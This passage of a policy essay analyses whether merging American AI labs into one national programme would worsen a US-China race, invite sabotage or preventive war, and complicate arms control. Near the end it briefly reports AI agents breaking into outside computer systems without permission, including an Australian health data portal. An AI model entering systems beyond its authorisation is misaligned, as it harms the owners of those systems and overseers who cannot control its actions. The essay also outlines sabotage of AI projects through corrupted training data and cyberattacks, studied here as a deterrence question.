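Like Aschenbrenner, Hadshar and Davidson begin their analysis of racing with the argument that pooled computing power should speed up the American project, and that a longer lead would give the United States less reason to race.

They think several things could cancel the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects might mean fewer new ideas. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more quickly and efficiently than the United States had. It might also try to slow the American programme down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

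The following example, which uses invented speeds, shows how much depends on the rival's response. Suppose the United States is 24 months from the dangerous stage, when AI begins to surpass humans, and China is 36 months from it. The American lead is then 12 months.

| Case | United States arrives after | China arrives after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |
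| The US merges and works a third faster | 18 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| China replies and works a fifth faster | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| China replies and works a third faster | 18 months | 27 months | 9 months |
| Bureaucracy cuts the US gain to a tenth; China works a fifth faster | 22 months | 30 months | 8 months |

If both countries speed up by a third, the American lead shrinks, because China has further to go and so saves more months. China needs to speed up by only a fifth to cancel the whole American gain. In either case, the dangerous stage arrives six months sooner than it would without mergers, which leaves less time for safety research.

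The proportional gain from a merger depends on how widely the chips were spread among firms beforehand. If four equal firms pool their chips, the new programme has four times as many as any of them had, whether the firms are American or Chinese. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, but that alone doesn't make its proportional gain smaller. The shortage would hurt China more if reaching the dangerous stage took some minimum amount of computing power that even a merged Chinese programme couldn't assemble.

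A longer lead may also be politically hard to use. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a government that merges its laboratories to beat China may find it harder to defend a pause at the crucial moment, even if it has more time. The argument against pausing might resemble Kuiken's answer when Axios asked him about the danger of losing control of AGI. He said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. He accepted that there were risks, but spoke of confronting them along the way.

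In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do with a year's lead. The winner could hack the rival's programme, seek a United Nations ban, bomb data centres, license the technology to China or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that advocates of racing have chosen among these options or could get a government to carry out their choice. Aschenbrenner's partial answer is to offer other countries a share of the benefits, and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them, if they stay out of the race and accept safety rules. But his plan also includes enforcing non-proliferation if necessary, and a government that doubted the promise would have a strong reason to build its own system while it still could.

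Using the lead for safety is easier to defend than using it for victory, since a six-month pause could leave the winner with a more reliable system. But the pause wouldn't make China's system any safer when it arrived a few months later, unless the winner shared what it had learned.

Although Hadshar and Davidson leave the overall effect open, their best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. They present the paper as a rough research note and list several things that could show them to be wrong. On racing, they would reconsider if China had too little computing power to compete or if the American merger turned out to be surprisingly efficient. They would also think better of a merger if only a merged programme could be made secure, or if regulation had little chance of restraining separate Western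 firms. (Their largest objection to a merger concerns who would control it.)

### Theft as a deduction from the lead

If China copied the best American model on the day it was finished, a 12-month lead would shrink to the time China needed to get the copy working. For planning, the relevant lead is therefore the nominal lead minus an allowance for theft.

Suppose a successful theft cuts the American lead to two months, the time China needs to set up the copy. If four American firms are equally advanced and China has an independent 20% chance of stealing from each, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 59%, and a nominal lead of 12 months averages about six. If the firms merge, China doesn't speed up and the nominal lead grows to 18 months, the merger lengthens the average lead as long as the chance of theft from the merged firm is below 74%. If China merges its firms too and the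 nominal lead falls to nine months, that chance has to be below 41%.

So a merged programme could be considerably easier to steal from than any single firm and still come out ahead, though that margin is much smaller if China also merges its developers. Hadshar and Davidson give reasons why merging could make theft either harder or easier. One programme has fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and better access to government protection. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, and a very large programme could have more of these than the separate firms did. It would also be a more valuable target, which might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready.

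They think a merger would do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill to attack a well-defended target and a strong reason to try. They also think the government could provide or require strong security at several firms, which would make the security argument for merging much weaker.

The averages above are a poor guide to how long the United States could pause, because in any particular case it would have either its full lead or two months, and it might not know which. A government that hadn't noticed the theft could pause for six months believing it was 18 months ahead. Aschenbrenner imagines officials weighing a three-month delay for safety just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model. Even a suspicion of theft could make them unwilling to pause.

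*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which supports government involvement, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If so, merging the laboratories without vetting all staff again would put the infiltrators in the same programme as the most valuable research. The claim is a better argument for tighter security now, at all four firms, than for a merger that might take years.

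Rivals can also obtain capabilities without a break-in. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One method is to buy ordinary access to a model and train another on its answers, which guards and secure buildings don't prevent. A merged programme could sell less access, and Hadshar and Davidson expect it would because it would have no Western competitor to keep up with, but its customers at home would lose that access too.

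### Is China racing to AGI?

Much of the case for a merger assumes that China is already in the race or soon will be. There is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on a forthcoming paper by critics of the race narrative. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, with economic growth and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths" for general AI but doesn't commit to any particular one.

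Published plans are weak evidence, because a government can keep a military programme out of them. The lack of any concerted move to centralise computing power counts for more. Such a move would be expensive and hard to hide, and a state-led effort to build AGI at scale would need it. (The American government would fail this test too.)

Chinese firms have more ambitious goals than those in their government's documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, including its stock-market flotation, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a general AI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A national programme would have to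 choose between these approaches or divide its resources among them.

American officials point to other evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. The Commission found that the Chinese army is seeking advanced Nvidia chips for military AI, according to a CNBC report that UA.News summarised in *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). According to Guancha, the Commission's August report described a systematic effort to gather industrial data that could help China build robots for commercial and military use. All of this could be true without a race to AGI, because a government that saw AI as something like electricity would also want it in its factories and its army.

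Having advised the United States to race, the Commission is now badly placed to learn whether China is racing too. In July, Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years, and he later complained that many of the meetings he had requested never took place. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology whom Guancha quotes, said Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in policy and would gain little by letting technology executives talk to it frankly. Guancha calls the Commission hawkish and accuses it of hype. Distrust of this kind worsens the security dilemma.

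### How the story of a race shaped American policy

American companies have used the threat of China for many purposes. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed to American intelligence officers that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and said his company would need billions of public dollars to match it. One of the officials came to think the claim was only a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

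The companies' self-interest doesn't make them wrong about China, and some officials with nothing to sell reached similar views. Under President Biden, fear that China would reach AGI first helped justify restricting its access to advanced chips. Under President Trump, the race became an argument for deregulation and for selling American technology widely. One of his AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. The two administrations therefore meant quite different things by "winning", and neither tried to merge the laboratories. Anthropic (2026), which would lose its independence in a merger, credits the American lead to an innovative group of companies and says the task now is mostly to avoid squandering that lead.

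American talk of a race may affect opinion in China. After the Trump administration published its AI plan in 2025, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is a single remark, which an American researcher relayed to Transformer, but it describes the security dilemma. A merger in the name of the same race would be a much stronger signal than the first line of a policy document.

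In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma and argue that its payoffs leave out most of the danger. In their view, racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and it makes the opponent more likely to race. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun.

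If they are right about the payoffs, the two states are closer to Jervis's Stag Hunt, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. A merged American programme could then provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat. China's chip shortage is the best reason to doubt that this effort would succeed. In November the Commission judged that the gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News. This partly meets the condition on which Hadshar and Davidson said they would reconsider. But it also means the United States can keep much of its lead without a merger, if the controls hold. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, and the Commerce Department has only just issued a rule to stop them.

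A merger might lengthen the American lead for a while and still make the security dilemma worse. If China failed to catch up, it could become more frightened, which would give it stronger reasons to steal models or attack the programme.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

Comparisons with the atomic bomb have influenced how American officials talk about AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions of people. By that standard, a merger has a drawback, since it could replace several such people with one.

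She also points out that a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, whereas a released AI model does much of its harm later, when other people misuse it. Two experts she quotes argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful, general-purpose capability that others can improve. The Manhattan Project did not need sales to the public to fund its work. A merged AI programme would either sell access to its models, which would give rivals a chance to copy the models' abilities, or keep the models secret and rely on government money.

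Aschenbrenner mentions in a footnote that the wartime project was also secret, even from Congress and the Vice President. He doesn't want to repeat that, and nobody could merge four famous companies and build his proposed trillion-dollar computing cluster in secret anyway. China would know about the programme long before it produced anything and would have years to respond.

Aschenbrenner finds a better parallel in how slowly the American government acted. Einstein signed his letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. This shows that a government can ignore a technology for two years and then move very fast. The same could happen in China, where the government now treats AI as a tool for industry but might change its mind after an American merger.

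Gwern argues that the success of the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union every reason to build a bomb of its own. The United States began the project because it feared Germany would get the bomb first, and carried on after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme. The American monopoly lasted four years, much longer than the lead anyone expects a merged AI programme to have, and it ended in an arms race.

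## Whether one programme invites sabotage or preventive attack

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. The Soviet Union answered the American atomic monopoly by building its own bomb, and some people in the West wanted to prevent that by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. A country that fell behind in AI would face the same choice between catching up with the leader and stopping it. A preventive attack on an AI programme could be anything from a computer virus to a missile strike.

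### Why a weakening state might fight

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should do better by agreeing on a division that reflects their strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fail to agree. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a particular bargain to war, but one of them will have reason to break it later and no higher authority can enforce it. He compares them to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to kill the other by stealth.

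In the usual account of the security dilemma, states distrust each other because they can't see each other's motives or because those motives may change. In Fearon's account, states may fight even when they understand each other perfectly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that a large and rapid shift in power is the common mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over strategic territory.

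Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods, and one of them is about to weaken. If that state fights in the first period, it has an even chance of winning the whole prize in all ten, which is worth 5 on average, minus its losses from the war. From the second period on, its chance of winning would be only one in ten. Its rival could offer it the entire prize in the first period, but after that would have no reason to give it more than a tenth, because the weakened state couldn't expect to win more by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (9 × 0.1), or 1.9, to the weakening state, so it does better by fighting in the first period unless its losses from the war would exceed 3.1.

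If war costs each side 1, each can expect 4 from fighting. Both would do better if the rival kept a promise to pay the weakening state 0.45 in every period, which would give the weakening state 4.5 and the rival 5.5. But once the balance had shifted, the rival could cut the payments to 0.1 without fear of a fight. The weakening state can foresee this, so it has reason to attack while it still has an even chance of winning.

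The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the state's chance of winning fell by only five percentage points per period until it reached 10%, the rival could again hand over the whole prize in the first period, and the state would still have a 45% chance of winning a war in the second. Peace could then be worth up to 5.05 to the state, more than war would be even if fighting caused no losses.

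Nuclear weapons make war more destructive. If the weakening state would lose 1 in an ordinary war and another 50 from nuclear retaliation, five times the value of everything in dispute, war leaves it worse off than peace once the chance of retaliation exceeds about 4%. Uncertainty about the shift in power also lowers the gain from war, because if the shift never comes, the state keeps its even chance of winning and can get up to 5.5 from peace.

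| Chance that the shift comes | Most that peace can yield | War pays only if it costs less than | Risk of nuclear retaliation that makes war a losing bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| 75% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.6% |
| 25% | 4.6 | 0.4 | None needed: an ordinary war already costs too much |
| 10% | 5.1 | War never pays | None needed |

Nobody has numbers like these for AI, but the example suggests that attacking a nuclear power over a technology that might disappoint is usually a bad bet. It assumes, however, that losing the prize is far less bad than nuclear destruction. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might reject that assumption.

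A state can gain more easily from sabotage than from war. If a covert operation delays the shift by one period, the state can claim half of that period's prize instead of a tenth, a gain of about 0.4 of the prize. The losses from a quiet cyberattack might well be smaller than that gain.

### What a merger would change

A merger of the American laboratories could make preventive action more attractive to China even if China's aims stayed the same. Pooled chips and government money might lead Beijing to expect a larger shift in power, and an official programme to build superintelligence would make the shift seem more certain. In the table, raising the certainty from 50% to 75% increases the losses at which war stops being worthwhile from 1.3 to 2.2.

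A single programme run by the government might also alarm Chinese leaders more than private development does. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI developed by a private laboratory. They would find that harder to doubt if the government ran the laboratory.

A merger also puts the targets in fewer places. A thief needs to get into only one firm, so a merger gives him fewer chances. But it helps a saboteur, who today would have to disable all four firms to stop American progress. If he has an independent 30% chance of disabling each firm, he has a 0.8% chance of disabling all four. Even if a merged programme were twice as secure as each firm, he would have a 15% chance of disabling it.

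The difference would be smaller in practice, because the four firms rely on many of the same chip factories, so one attack could hurt them all, and a merged programme could keep its data centres scattered across the country. But the merged programme would still have one management, one codebase and probably one main training run at a time. An intruder who reached those could do far more damage than at any single firm today.

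*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that the mechanism Fearon describes contributes to a significant risk of war. The conclusion depends on other governments expecting superintelligence to bring a large and sudden shift in power.

### Why racing might defeat itself

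Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence rests on assumptions that, if granted, also count against racing. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to know this. A rival that believed the same thing would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project could finish.

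On their account, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because other states could keep up or step in early if it came gradually. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that could still retaliate would not be at the winner's mercy. Racing therefore makes most sense in the same situation that makes Powell's mechanism most dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman expect any attack to be limited, because all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. The attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, gambling that it could wipe out the American lead without provoking full retaliation. They cite as evidence a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. However, players in a war game risk nothing, so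 it is a weak guide to what governments would do.

A project could avoid sabotage or preventive attack if its rivals had not yet grasped what superintelligence meant, if it could stay secret, or if they thought they could still win. A merger would make all three less likely. A national programme could hardly be founded in secret, its founding would show every foreign government that Washington took superintelligence seriously, and a longer American lead would leave rivals with less hope of winning. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals would keep that hope only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

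A longer lead gives a rival more to fear from waiting, which makes the lead harder to use for a pause. Better security has a similar drawback. The United States gains little from racing if foreign spies can copy the project's work, but stopping them removes a peaceful way for rivals to catch up. Extreme security would probably also require extreme centralisation, which would leave the project more exposed to a single military attack.

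One of their examples shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose American officials think they have a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if they don't. If they care only about national survival, they will build it, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% one. But building it could also provoke a catastrophic war. If the risk of that war is above about 11%, then by the same reasoning, building is no longer the safer choice.

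Katzke and Futerman believe the combined dangers, including damage to democracy at home, are great enough that both states would prefer mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's Stag Hunt. They argue that the case for racing depends on governments being rational and well informed, but they do not claim to show that real governments are. If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was a fantasy, they would have little reason to attack an American project, but the United States would also have much less reason to race them.

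### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) see the same danger and try to base a system of deterrence on it. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and if every state expects this, none will try. They claim that the great powers are already in this position and that no treaty is needed to create it.

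"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating actions a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state could first spy on developers' messages and devices. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. After that, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then attack them physically, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

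Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its programme from sabotage or attack. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies, hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

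Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan-style project, which they picture as a compound in the American desert full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily find it, and rivals could attack it before it finished its work. Hendrycks and colleagues don't believe China would wait to see whether the United States would dominate it with superintelligence or lose control of the system. They expect that such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

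*Superintelligence Strategy* objects that a single project would be exposed to attack, but its own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on that exposure, because it works only if each side can disable the other's programme. The paper therefore wants states to agree not to fortify large data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. It also wants data centres built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. One big programme in a desert fits this design much better than four companies with data centres all over the country. A merger could therefore make deterrence by sabotage more practical, but it would make the outcome worse if deterrence failed.

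The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A state with second-strike capability can safely wait, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, and it may not know when that will be. In Jervis's terms, this creates an advantage to striking first.

It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. When four companies improve their models every few months, no single release obviously crosses a line. Hendrycks and colleagues call setting escalation thresholds a "wicked problem", one with no clear or final solution. Stating a precise red line is of limited help because, as Mueller points out, an opponent can then safely go right up to it. Founding a national programme would be a much clearer event than another product release, but a rival might decide that it crossed the line.

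The attacks might also fail. Mueller thinks that the size and diversity of America's AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively, and that a few physical strikes with low casualties would not be enough to cripple it. Destroying data centres would leave the researchers and most of what they had learned. Covert sabotage is easier to hide because training runs are hard to predict even without interference, but that also means the saboteur may not be able to tell whether it worked.

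The victim faces the same uncertainty and might blame an enemy for a training run that failed on its own. If AI agents broke into another country's national programme, as OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July, that country's government would have good reason to suspect deliberate sabotage.

MAIM also assumes that the threat of sabotage restrains both sides, but one may have much more to lose than the other. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy its opponent's more valuable one. If a merger put the United States far ahead, China would have less to fear from an exchange of sabotage, and the United States might have to threaten something worse to deter it. China might doubt that the United States would carry out such a threat.

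### Why war is unlikely, and when it might not be

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. On this last point they cite a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND.

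Mueller adds that wars between states are rare, especially since 1945, and that wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because everyone can see how much damage they would do. He also suggests that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, believing that China would put it to better use. In that case, a preventive attack would be counterproductive and espionage would be a priority.

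These arguments apply best before a merger. A data centre looks harmless when it answers customers' questions, but not when it is part of a government programme whose declared purpose is to win a race to superintelligence. Leaders may also be less inclined now to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The White House put "Super Intelligence" in the name of its September accord, though a name is poor evidence of what officials believe.

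Rendall and colleagues still think that states might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Mueller, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Much of the disagreement about preventive war is over how quickly AI would shift power between states. In the worked example, a state had reason to fight if it expected to lose power all at once, but not if it was losing power slowly.

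A war could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on that country or weaken its economy or armed forces. In such a war, a national programme would be a more obvious military target than a company's data centres. A merger would not reduce the dependence on Taiwanese factories.

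A laggard might attack, but so might a state that already had AGI, to stop others from getting it. Mueller cites the same paper by Burdette and Demelash for this second risk. China would have to consider it if the United States built a single programme and gained a long lead, whatever Washington promised about peaceful use.

### Which defences a single programme makes easier

Mueller sorts ways to avert a preventive attack by their effect on the attacker. A state can make the attack likely to fail (denial), make it too damaging to the attacker (punishment), or make not attacking more acceptable (reassurance).

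Denial includes hiding or fortifying targets, intercepting attacks, and keeping spare capacity so that the programme can recover. Mueller warns against creating a "single point of failure", the most obvious danger of a merger. But he also expects private companies to resist expensive precautions that slow them down. A government could order its own programme to take these precautions and could pay for the extra sites. A merger therefore helps with denial only if the government gives up some of the efficiency that was a reason for merging, which it might not do if it is in a hurry.

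A state could probably punish an attack more easily if it had one programme. China might doubt that the United States would go to war over damage to a private company's servers, but it would doubt this less if the target were a major national security project. The government could also watch one programme more closely for intrusions, which would help it work out whom to retaliate against. Having one programme would help least against small, deniable sabotage, where the attacker may expect not to be caught and a nuclear threat is hard to believe. Mueller writes that one way to make threats more credible is to place likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite.

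A single programme would do the most damage to a state's ability to reassure its rivals. Mueller observes that foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and that when a state's actions and words don't match, they believe the actions. A country that had just put all its best laboratories under government direction would have trouble persuading Beijing that it wanted only safety. It could leave the programme open to attack as a sign of good faith, an option Mueller mentions that would be hard to carry out with today's scattered private industry. But any government would struggle to explain to voters why it had left its most valuable project undefended.

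A merger might help by reducing exaggerated claims about what AGI could do in war. Mueller advises the leader in a race against such claims, but he sees little chance that Washington could calm expectations on its own, because companies have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investors. A publicly funded programme would have no investors to impress, but it would have to ask Congress for money every year, and the threat from China would be the obvious argument to use.

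## What rivals can observe and what they can agree on

Chinese officials would read those budget requests, just as they can now read what American AI companies publish and try their products. The more a government can see of a rival's programme, the less it has to guess, and it can rely more on promises it can check. Merging a country's developers would change both what outsiders can see and whom they can bargain with.

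### What a merger would hide

Companies reveal a good deal about their AI because they need customers. They announce models, publish test scores and sell access abroad, and some release open-weight models, which outsiders can examine directly. A foreign government can test an American model's capabilities by buying a subscription. A state programme without customers would have little reason to publish anything, and its rivals would probably assume that whatever it kept secret was military.

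AI companies disclose less than they used to. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and that Google published data in 2022 on how capability grows with computing power. Today the companies hold the best information about automated AI research, and the law doesn't require them to disclose most of it. Foreign governments already know much more about American products than about American research, so in a merger they would mainly lose information about the products.

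The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, expect commercial incentives to keep major advances fairly public. But they warn that a visible commercial sector can also mislead rivals by serving as cover for military work.

In her chapter, Sarah Kreps sees another drawback in leaving development to companies. Their timetables and incentives can differ from their government's, which she thinks could muddle the signals between states and let a corporate misstep cause an escalation. If one official body ran all frontier development, Beijing would at least know who was making the decisions and whom to contact. But Kreps wants outsiders to track progress partly through published evaluations and disclosures about models, which a state programme could stop issuing. The programme would have more trouble hiding how much computing power it used.

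In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high under an American national project and medium under today's lightly regulated companies. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour a global halt over both. They also list measuring the American lead as an unsolved research problem. If Washington would have trouble measuring its own lead, Beijing would have more trouble, especially once the models were no longer on sale.

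### Why AI is hard to control by treaty

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian versions look alike, and it is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors can't check one use without seeing many others.

Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it has a narrower range of uses. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can examine a power station without learning much about the host country's tanks or aircraft. To check a promise about a general-purpose AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and the government's plans for using it. That could expose both commercial secrets and military weaknesses, so the host could not accept an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating. Vaynman and Volpe think this obstacle would remain even if political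 relations were good.

AI also removes differences that used to make weapons easy to recognise. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to shorten such conversions from months to hours. A warship that steers itself needs no crew quarters, so it could look like a cargo ship.

A single national programme could take frontier AI part of the way out of the dead zone. If a government moved all frontier development into a few dedicated facilities, foreign inspectors could visit them without seeing the secrets of the banks and hospitals that use AI, and the programme would be more like the nuclear industry. But the armed forces would want to keep inspectors out if the same facilities also did military work, and the programme would still be entangled with the civilian economy if it kept selling its models to the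 public.

Governments can also create differences between military and civilian uses that the technology itself doesn't provide. The United States and the Soviet Union at first deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while the civilian space authorities kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads. These choices made the two easy to tell apart, though they weren't made for that purpose. A government that merged its AI developers could also put military AI in a separate organisation, but it would lose some of the efficiency it sought from the merger.

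### A cartel with few members

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable. Its members might put verifiable watermarks into military systems, run them on distinctive hardware cut off from civilian networks, and require that people be able to follow how the systems reach decisions. The members would submit to audits and supply advanced military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards. These examples are preliminary. A watermark would identify a system as military, but an unmarked system could be military too, so auditors would still have to do most of the checking.

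On their account, cartels work best when they have few members with similar interests and capabilities, because the members can then coordinate their policies and enforce them. Trust is another reason to keep the number small. In the version of the Stag Hunt with a severe penalty for being exploited, a player had to be about 89% sure that the others would hold back before doing the same. Suppose each member of a cartel has an independent 90% chance of keeping the rules, and a single cheat leaves everyone else exploited. A member with one partner can be 90% sure and should comply. With two partners the figure falls to 81%, and with four it falls to 66%. Both are below the threshold, so the member should cheat, even though each partner is still 90% likely to comply.

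If Beijing regarded each of the four American companies as a separate risk, a merger would make it easier for Beijing to show restraint. So would a law that bound all four, as long as Beijing believed Washington would enforce it.

A small cartel leaves most of the world outside. Vaynman and Volpe would impose stricter rules on non-members, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it barred India from sensitive technology until 2008. But they think a deal between only two powers would cover too little, because many states and companies, as well as the European Union, have significant AI capabilities. If only American companies and perhaps a few Chinese ones are near the frontier, a deal between their two governments would cover more than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. It would still do nothing about open-weight models that others had already downloaded.

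Companies would also need a reason to join. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out could have cost them $600 million a year, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI companies would join for similar reasons if governments reserved military contracts for members. A government could just order a national programme to join.

Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that the cartel would work only if reaching AGI first did not let one state eliminate its adversaries, blurring the line between civilian and military systems did not bring large or lasting gains, and the rules did not force companies to reveal information that would weaken them. They also assume that companies will keep leading development in fairly public view and that the United States and China will stay roughly level. Aschenbrenner's proposed project would break several of these conditions,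 since it would move research into guarded facilities to win a lead he expects to be decisive. A merger might give the cartel fewer members, but they would be less equal and have more to gain from cheating.

### Misjudging a rival and racing it

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She concludes that a faster route to AGI could be safer if governments could watch each other's progress. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival might interpret their actions, though she accepts that it could compound mistaken assumptions and that governments might rely on it too heavily.

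Kreps's argument and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues concern different dangers, though they seem to contradict each other. Kreps worries that a government will misjudge its rival and blunder into a crisis. In the race model, teams that know each other's capabilities often take greater risks than teams that know nothing. The danger there is that a developer judges its rival correctly and cuts safety to beat it.

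Discovering how far a rival has progressed can reduce the danger of surprise but increase the danger that developers rush precautions. Suppose American officials believe that a Chinese laboratory is a year behind and then learn that it is only a month behind. They are now less likely to be taken by surprise, but the leading American developer has 11 fewer months to spend on precautions if it wants to stay ahead. If they had learned that the laboratory was two years behind, both dangers would have fallen.

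If a government had evidence that a rival was keeping to its precautions, it could stop assuming the worst, and its own developers would have less reason to cut corners. But much of the evidence that a rival is holding back, such as how much computing power it uses, also shows how far its AI development has progressed.

A state that opened its programme while its rival stayed secret could be at a disadvantage, and Kreps calls this a genuine prisoner's dilemma. She suggests small, verifiable steps towards openness instead of full disclosure. A merged programme might well be faster, but her argument supports merging only if the programme is also open. In 2025 she expected AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, a faster route would shorten the period of uncertainty by less and leave less time for safety research.

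### Whose accident it is

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 developers' own AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission, including a government health data portal in Australia. Suppose instead that such an agent had belonged to an American government programme and entered a Chinese ministry's computers.

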